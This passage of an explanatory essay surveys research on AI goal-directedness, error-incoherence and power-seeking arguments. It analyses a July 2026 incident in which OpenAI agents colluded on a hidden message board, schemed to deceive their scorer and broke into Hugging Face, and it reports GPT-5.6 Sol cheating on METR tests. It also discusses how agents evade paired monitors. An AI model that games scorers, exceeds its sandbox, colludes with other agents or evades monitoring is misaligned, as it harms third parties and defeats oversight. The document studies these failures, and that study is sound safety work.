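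| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In the last two tasks, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant Wikipedia passage along with the usual report.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that required measuring.

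The models' most common weakness was measuring the blocks. Each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and averaging 16 readings would cut this to 2.5%. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

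Greater ability also did not always lead to better performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but on the plan-and-execute task it did no better than models that were worse at building.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness depends more on the model than on the task, though all their tasks involve blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it was capable of building.

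The formula assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tests. If a model also underperforms when measuring a single block, it will look less able than it is, and the formula will overstate its goal-directedness. The formula also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that trades accuracy for brevity will take few readings. That is still a poor choice by the user's measure, which doesn't penalize extra readings.

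The scores are for models from early 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried thinking models but left them out because those models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Today's agents are much better at long tasks, so the scores may not apply to them.

### Rearranged mazes and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, the small open model that Okcu and colleagues also used. The model had to reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text, one move at a time, with the whole maze in view. Its share of optimal moves fell as the mazes became larger and had more walls.

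Arghal and colleagues then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. A model that just tended to move right would do worse in the mirror image of a maze that suited it. None of the changes made a statistically significant difference to gpt-oss-20b's performance, which is some evidence that it was responding to the position of the goal.

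Arghal and colleagues also added intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training texts that keys matter in games, and that this association competed with the instructions.

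In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. This preference isn't a mistake, since the paths were the same length. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

Some of the model's wrong moves might be reasonable if it has a wrong picture of the maze. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes identified roughly 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were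 right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because, with only four directions to choose from, some wrong moves will match the reconstructed map by luck. The real maze also accounted for more of the moves (87%) than the reconstructed one. The match improved when the researchers accepted any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but accepting more positions makes a match more likely anyway.

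The probes could also predict some of the model's future moves. They got the next five all right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers altered its activity to represent a different maze. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once. Altering a single layer at the positions the probes read had no effect.

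### Consistent and erratic failure

A coding agent might fail at the same repair ten times. If it deletes the failing tests every time, its failure is consistent, and a developer might suspect that it is pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes vary, such as deleting the tests on one run, editing the wrong file on two and forgetting the task on another, its failure is erratic, and no single goal explains it well. It matters which kind of failure is more common because many arguments about dangerous AI concern a competent system that steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

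Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by running a model many times on the same task. For a numerical answer with target *t*, let *y* be the answer in one run and *m* the average answer over all the runs. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(*t* – *y*)²] = (*t* – *m*)² + E[(*y* – *m*)²]

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. If half the runs give 12 and half give 14, the average is 13, the squared bias is 9, the variance is 1, and the total error is 10. If half give 7 and half give 13, the average is 10, so the bias is zero and the total error of 9 is all variance.

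Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all the questions, divided by the error summed over all the questions. It is 0 when every error is consistent and 1 when the errors cancel out on average. The first set of answers has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and the second has an error-incoherence of 1.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly replace squared error with cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, and measure bias and variance with KL divergence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. The average forecast, a geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is 50/50. The bias is then ln 2 = 0.693, the variance is 0.223, and the error-incoherence is 0.223/(0.693 + 0.223), or 24%.

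The experiments used five kinds of task, each with a target to measure bias against:

| Task | What a run produces | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions | An answer, or a probability for each option | The correct answer |
| MMLU, general-knowledge questions | An answer | The correct answer |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | Code that passes or fails a set of tests | Passing every test |
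| Safety questions, for instance about being disconnected | A choice between responses | The response marked as desirable |
| A synthetic optimizer | A path across a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of example questions with three runs each, so the variance includes the model's sensitivity to the examples as well as the randomness of sampling.

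### Length, difficulty and size

Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by average reasoning length, and error-incoherence rose from the shortest group to the longest on all the main tasks. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

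Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. The researchers therefore split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions.

Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. Runs that went on unusually long under the same budget may have done so because something had already gone wrong.

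Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent. Averaging divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged, so with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence from 75% to 43%. The researchers confirmed this pattern with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. However, an agent can't use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a database.

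The effect of model size varied with question difficulty and model family. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar result on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU.

The synthetic task showed the clearest effect of model size. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. But these networks always chose the most likely token, so repeated runs from the same starting point would have been identical. The variance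 therefore reflects differences across 4,096 starting points, not disagreement between repeated runs.

### What the measure does with a pass-or-fail test

A single software test shows what error-incoherence can and can't compare. Let a passing run count as 1 and a failing run as 0, with a target of 1, and suppose the agent passes with probability *p*. Its average result is *p*, so:

- squared bias = (1 – *p*)²
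- variance = *p*(1 – *p*)
- total error = 1 – *p*

Dividing the variance by the total error leaves *p*. For one test, error-incoherence is therefore just the success rate, provided the agent sometimes fails.

An agent that passes half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%. If its developer improves it until it passes 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 90%, even though it fails a fifth as often and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Calling the improved agent "more incoherent" would mislead anyone who didn't know the definition.

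With many tests, the measure becomes more informative because it can distinguish erratic failures from consistent ones when agents have the same error rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent ran again (for SWE-bench, after weighting every task equally regardless of its number of tests). Suppose two agents each fail 20% of tests overall. One fails the same 20 tests out of 100 on every run, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has an 80% chance of passing each test on any run, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

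Comparisons are therefore safest between groups with similar error rates, such as the long and short runs on the same questions. Differences in error rate also do not explain why error-incoherence rises with difficulty. On a single test, lower success means lower error-incoherence, so the arithmetic alone would have made error-incoherence fall on harder tasks.

However, some SWE-bench tests already pass before the agent starts work. If the agent breaks one of these in one run out of 30, the error-incoherence for that test is 97%. Longer runs give the agent more chances to cause such occasional failures, which could explain part of the trend. These would be real erratic failures, but they differ from an agent losing track of its goal.

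Comparisons between small and large models are the most open to distortion. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models improved the fastest, and a rise in success from 30% to 60% on one test would by itself raise error-incoherence from 30% to 60%. The KL version doesn't equal the success rate *p*, but it also tends to rise with it when a model answers with a single letter. Some of the apparent increase in error-incoherence with model size may therefore be a side effect of improvement. Improvement can't explain the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. That fall suggests that large models' remaining errors are concentrated on questions they consistently get wrong.

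The target can also distort the measure. Code that fails a test in a different way on each run still gets 0 every time, so those failures count as perfectly consistent. Hägele and colleagues also assume the answer keys are correct. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears biased.

### The comparison with industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their summary on Anthropic's alignment blog that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't claim that erratic systems are safe, since such a failure could still be catastrophic.

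They expect this partly because a language model has to be trained to act as an optimizer, and nobody knows whether that training will be more robust than training it to want the right things. They also expect it because variance builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. If each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100. If the agent also removes half of the accumulated deviation at every step, the variance levels off at about 1.33. A coding agent that reads test results and repairs its mistakes corrects itself in this way, but an agent whose actions can't be undone may not.

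Hägele and colleagues expect one type of consistent failure to remain as models improve. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They expect the first gap and the variance to shrink, leaving the second, so they want relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch between the objective and the intention, so their experiments can't measure the second gap. If the target is passing a set of tests, their method would record no error for an agent that passes them with useless code.

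### Disputes over bias and coherence

Bias in these experiments measures how far a model's output is from the experimenter's target, and a model can be far from that target without pursuing a different one. For example, a model that knows nothing about a question might give each of four options 25% on every run. Its output has no variance, so all of its error counts as bias, even though the model has no wrong goal.

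RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the synthetic optimizer experiment. He argues that the small networks had high bias because they lacked the ability to follow the path, so they provide little evidence about a capable system that could do what its developers want but does something else. He also points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" by the paper's definition while making almost no errors. In his view, the paper relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" when it draws conclusions about safety.

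A member of the research team replied in the comments that some of the writing had overstated the implications. They agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper calls the measure error-incoherence. It still includes a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. But the coherence rankings were based partly on how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, which is different from whether its errors agree between runs.

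An agent can also pursue one goal by varied means. Another commenter on RobertM's essay notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player's moves differ from game to game, and a measure applied to those moves would count the variation as noise. Measuring outcomes partly avoids this problem because a coding agent can repair a file in ten different ways and pass the tests every time.

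An agent that steadily pursues a harmful goal can still have high error-incoherence. Suppose an agent sets out to sabotage a program with ten tests and breaks one of them, chosen at random, on each run. Each test passes 90% of the time, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If the agent broke the same test every time, the figure would be 0%, even though its goal and the amount of damage would be the same. A high value therefore can't rule out steady pursuit of a wrong goal unless the experimenters have some idea of what that goal would be and measure progress toward it.

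One commenter defends the paper's reasoning about safety. If a model's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do, it should know the best way to pursue whatever goal it has, and its failures should usually be consistent. Erratic failures would then be evidence against this combination of high ability and a wrong goal. RobertM replies that a deceptive system would appear friendly while anyone was measuring it. Both points can be true. The experiments are weak evidence about how today's models fail on ordinary tasks, and even the paper's defender calls the evidence about much more capable systems extremely weak.

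RobertM also disputes the argument about optimizers. Hägele and colleagues say that optimizers of a fixed loss make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. But systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small share, and language models write it very well because developers train them to. Developers are now training agents to finish long tasks, so the rarity of optimizers among all possible systems is weak evidence about what that training will produce.

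### Explanations for erratic errors

The strongest finding, that longer runs have less consistent errors, has also drawn criticism. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may cause this pattern. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the four answer options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer runs would then vary more for any model, even on equally difficult questions. If so, the results don't reveal an instability specific to these models, though developers can still expect more varied errors from long runs on questions like these.

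*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single number can't distinguish between different causes of failure. An agent may have read an important instruction early on and lost track of it, never looked for information it needed, or understood everything and chosen badly. The essay predicts that the first cause explains most of the erratic errors in long runs. To test this, it proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent a way to ask for more information. The cause was probably lost context if the reminder prevents the failure, or missing information if the failure disappears when the agent asks.

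The essay reports no results from this test, but the tower experiments fit the second cause. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that more readings would help and could have taken them, but didn't. Giving it a better memory would not have fixed that problem.

The kind of failure also determines how much testing a developer needs. A consistent failure appears on the first run that meets the right conditions. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30 runs, the usual number in these experiments. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for individual questions. Without repeated runs under the same conditions, researchers can't separate bias from variance in a single event, such as the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

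## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and safety arguments that assume maximization

Nearly two decades before the intrusion, writers on AI safety were already arguing that a capable machine with almost any goal would take resources nobody had offered it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has a stable goal, meaning a ranking of outcomes in the world that stays the same from one situation to the next.
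2. It plans well, so it usually finds the actions that do best by that ranking.
3. Resources and continued operation help with most goals.
4. The system will therefore seek resources and resist shutdown, even at people's expense.

### What each step needs

The first premise is about a utility function that is fitted to an agent's observed choices and also predicts its choices in untested situations. Neither a high task score nor the training objective establishes that an agent has such a utility function, because agents with different aims can do equally well on both.

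Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues for this premise instead of assuming it. He claims that systems that merely seek goals will try to improve themselves. He argues that self-improving systems will then clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and in almost all cases protect those functions from change. He concludes that such systems will have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, where a drive is a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

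Language-model agents do not currently change in this way. The agent that repaired auth.ts ran on fixed weights, and its developers decide whether to change them, for their own reasons. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. But a weaker premise may be enough. If a prompt gives an agent a goal for a single run that lasts several days, the rest of the argument applies for those days.

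The second premise requires the system to succeed by its own ranking, whereas evaluators usually measure the task score. An agent that pursues a different goal may plan well and still score poorly. The planning also doesn't have to be optimal for the argument to matter, since a mediocre planner can still use a stolen password.

The third premise doesn't depend on any one of the three measures. It is a claim about the environment, that the same few things are useful under most of the measures an agent might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of it for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state *s* as

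POWER(*s*) = ((1 – *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) – *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward available from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-step value. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state permanently, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in will take the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

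Turner and colleagues then compare how many reward functions favour each action. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. For examples of this kind, Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the permutations of the rewards favour avoiding shutdown, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share to three quarters. The share can be much higher in a richer environment. In Pac-Man, for example, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

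The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to trained policies for future work. It also counts reward functions, but developers don't pick these at random. For example, the repair of auth.ts ends when the agent stops, and a measure that deducts points for time makes stopping the best action once the tests pass. We would still need to know which goals training tends to produce, and counting reward functions doesn't show this.

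The conclusion again depends on the fitted utility, this time on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports a conclusion about catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

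Whether such values restrain an agent depends on how much it would gain by acting against them. If an agent gains 1 point for each program it repairs and loses 20 for using a stolen password, it won't use the password to repair ten more programs, but it will to repair a thousand more. Thorstad calls the extreme case "rapid swamping", in which a goal the agent can feasibly achieve outweighs even the disempowerment of humanity. He accepts that training will get some goals wrong to some degree, but asks for an argument that the error will be large enough to cause rapid swamping.

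He also points out that language models understand moral constraints much better than the simple game-playing systems in the usual examples of misplaced goals. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence that it understood the moral constraint, but only in a hypothetical case. The agents in the July intrusion could also describe the limits of their task, yet most of those that found an opportunity to exceed those limits did so.

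### What the agents were asked to do, and what they did

Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public details from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

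Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its instructions were to use one specified flaw, with a warning that it would fail if it got in any other way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible.

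OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

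Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also go through the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Believing the check existed, hundreds of agents spent days on schemes to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these schemes, because the agents hoped to find material there that would show how the scorer worked.

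METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive appeared to be understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, and the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

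Earlier accounts described the motive differently. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's August technical report also emphasizes the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could contain both an answer and clues about the scoring. However, METR's account fits better because many of the agents were already confident that no legitimate solution existed.

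The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent did refuse to take part, and another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. These episodes weaken the case for inferring that a model will behave well because it answers questions about ethics well. They don't establish Thorstad's catastrophic claim, since nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were seeking lasting control over people.

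### Three readings of the attack

The simplest reading is that the agents maximized a badly specified score, like the vacuum cleaner that brings in its own dirt. A reader gave this explanation in a comment on an essay by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, writing that the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so.

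OpenAI's own descriptions show that whether the attack served the agents' task depends on the choice of score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report calls the same actions a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions can be right. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and by that measure the attack was worthless. The scoring software checked only for the right flag, so the attack was unnecessary. The attack could have been worth attempting only under the stricter scoring that the agents imagined. An agent that maximizes expected score acts on its evidence about the scorer, and these agents had misleading evidence.

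Persistence can also be rational under such a score. If an agent earns 1 point for passing and 0 for anything else, and the score ignores time, then giving up earns 0 and even a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing is better. Some agents made such calculations explicitly. One considered an extra trick for getting past the scorer, estimated that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the submission in more than 20%, and abandoned it.

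Many of the others joined without a clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help, hoping to find something interesting to share. A maximizer that understood the situation poorly could act this way, and so could an agent that habitually explores whatever system it can reach.

On this second reading, the behaviour is a habit that training strengthened. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found cases in which cheating had been rewarded. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the code into its answer, and received a positive reward, which reinforced the break-in. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over at least one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious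 cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents began sending these messages by generalizing from training with an official collaboration tool.

This evidence makes it likely that training contributed, but it doesn't show whether training produced a collection of habits or a general aim of scoring highly, because rewarding cheating would strengthen either. The evidence also comes only from OpenAI, since METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

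A third possibility is that the agents imitated what they read. Everything on the board became part of a newcomer's input, and by 11 July most of the board was about the attack. A model that tends to continue the pattern in front of it would join in, just as a simulator in janus's sense would keep a character consistent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Some new conventions also spread by copying, including a way of naming personal mailboxes that one agent adopted within minutes of seeing another's. But imitation can't explain how the board began, because the agent that started it was working alone on an impossible task and didn't know that others had set up an earlier board.

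### Evidence that would separate the readings

The three readings could all be partly true, with a few agents working toward a score, training making certain methods come readily to them, and hundreds of others following their example. Experiments could still measure how much each one contributes:

| Change to the situation | Maximizing the expected score | Trained habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
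| Tell agents, truthfully and convincingly, that nothing checks how they got the flag | They submit the calculated flag | Many keep probing | They do what others on the board are doing |
| Replace the impossible tasks with easy ones | They solve the tasks | They still probe when a tool fails | They join any activity they come across |
| Remove the board | They look for a way past the scorer alone | They probe alone | Most stay on the assigned task |
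| Fill the board with agents that stop and report a broken task | They use the information but keep looking for a way to pass | They keep probing | They stop and report too |

Some of OpenAI's data bears on the second row. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. Indiscriminate probing would not produce such a difference. A maximizer with no honest way to pass would produce it, but so would a habit of probing after repeated failure. OpenAI reports that probing during training was most common when tools or internet access weren't working.

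Comparing saved versions of the model would help test the second reading. If only versions saved after the training runs that rewarded infrastructure probing show that behaviour, and it disappears when developers repeat the training without those rewards, that would be strong evidence that training produced it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to ask whether misbehaviour traces back to specific reinforcement learning runs and whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

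### One agent or 1,200

The readings also depend on what counts as the agent. Most of the 1,200 instances had the same weights, so with the same scaffold and settings they shared one policy. But they received different inputs, and each had its own task and score, so one policy can produce conflicting aims. "Get my task to pass" refers to a different task in each run, just as two people who both want to win the same race want different results.

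The whole group's score would be the number of tasks passed. The two measures rank actions differently when helping others lowers an agent's own chance of passing. An agent with a 2% chance of passing might be able to run an experiment that ends its own run but raises the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The experiment would lower the agent's own expected score by 0.02 but raise the group's by 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 passes.

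METR found agents that accepted such trades. Several volunteered for experiments that could destroy their own target or end their run, mostly when they believed they had little left to lose. One with a very large remaining budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If its chance of passing really was zero, its own score gave it no reason either to refuse or to volunteer. The decision makes more sense if the agent also gave weight to the others' success. METR noticed no agents that worked only on their own tasks and left the useful work to others, although the agents did prefer work that would help them too.

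The agents were still far from acting as a single maximizer. One overwrote another's work, and some ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others began signing their messages to guard against impersonation. One agent agreed to sacrifice its run but then tried to delay doing so by two hours, and another agent had to pressure it.

This complicates the drive toward self-protection that Omohundro describes. A later text on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), acknowledges that losing one copy matters less when many are running. It still predicts that copies will want to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the shared utility function than of the others'. Yet some of the July agents gave up their runs. The evidence better supports the other half of the third premise. Of the 100 agents whose motives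 METR classified, 66 expressed a general interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for many purposes.

The most accurate description of the group is many instances of nearly the same agent that sometimes acted as a team. To contain them, though, it makes sense to treat all the instances and the board as a single system, because limiting one run would not have stopped another from using what the first had posted.

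### One model, three time horizons

About two weeks before the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol had already looked more or less capable depending on the measure used. METR (2026) was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

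GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what happens to such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
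|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An example shows why the figures differ. Suppose the model makes ten runs on tasks of a certain length, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (3 out of 6) if the cheating runs are excluded. This length is therefore above the model's 50% time horizon by the first rule, below it by the second, and exactly at it by the third.

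Dropping the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mainly where it can't find an honest solution, its honest success rate on all ten runs would be close to 30%, and dropping the cheating runs overstates its ability. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Which of the three rules is appropriate depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants working software should treat cheating as failure, whereas someone who wants to know what the model could get past an automatic check has reason to count some of it as success. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol acted rationally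 also depends on the rule, because cheating on a task it could have solved honestly lost it a point under METR's usual rule but not under the most lenient one.

### Working without the assumption of full rationality

Analysts can use much of the framework without deciding whether an agent maximizes anything. They can start by writing down the performance measure before the run, including how it scores forbidden methods and broken tasks. Suppose ExploitGym gave 0.2 points for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. An agent that was 95% sure a task was impossible would expect 0.19 points from reporting it and at most 0.05 from continuing honestly. Cheating with a 30% chance of success would still be worth more, at 0.30 points. If a failed attempt to cheat lost 0.2 points, the expected value of cheating would fall to 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, and reporting would be the best choice.

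A better measure may not change an agent's behaviour, however. The models Wang and colleagues tested kept answering questions whatever the penalty for mistakes, so developers have to check that an agent responds to the new measure.

Testing an agent under changed conditions also doesn't require a theory of its goals. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. The tendency therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and a good result in ChatGPT doesn't show that the same model is safe to use in a research environment. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board, so a test with a small budget would underestimate the risk.

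METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. But if a future model shows much less of this behaviour, it may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. To tell which, tests would have to include situations that the model can't easily recognize as tests.

Developers also need to plan for both consistent and erratic failure, since Hägele and colleagues found both in ordinary tasks. The usual remedy for consistent failure is to change the measure or the training, while the usual remedy for erratic failure is to limit the damage any single run can do. A shared channel can turn an erratic failure into a consistent one. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out of its sandbox by chance, the chance that at least one of 20,000 will do so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A message board can spread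 the method to hundreds of agents within hours, when the likely result would otherwise be a few isolated escapes.

The same distinction affects how much protection safeguards provide when used together. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, which is a reasonable estimate for agents that blunder at random. But the July agents often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks. An agent that finds one way to disguise an action may get it past both monitors, so together they could miss close to 10%.
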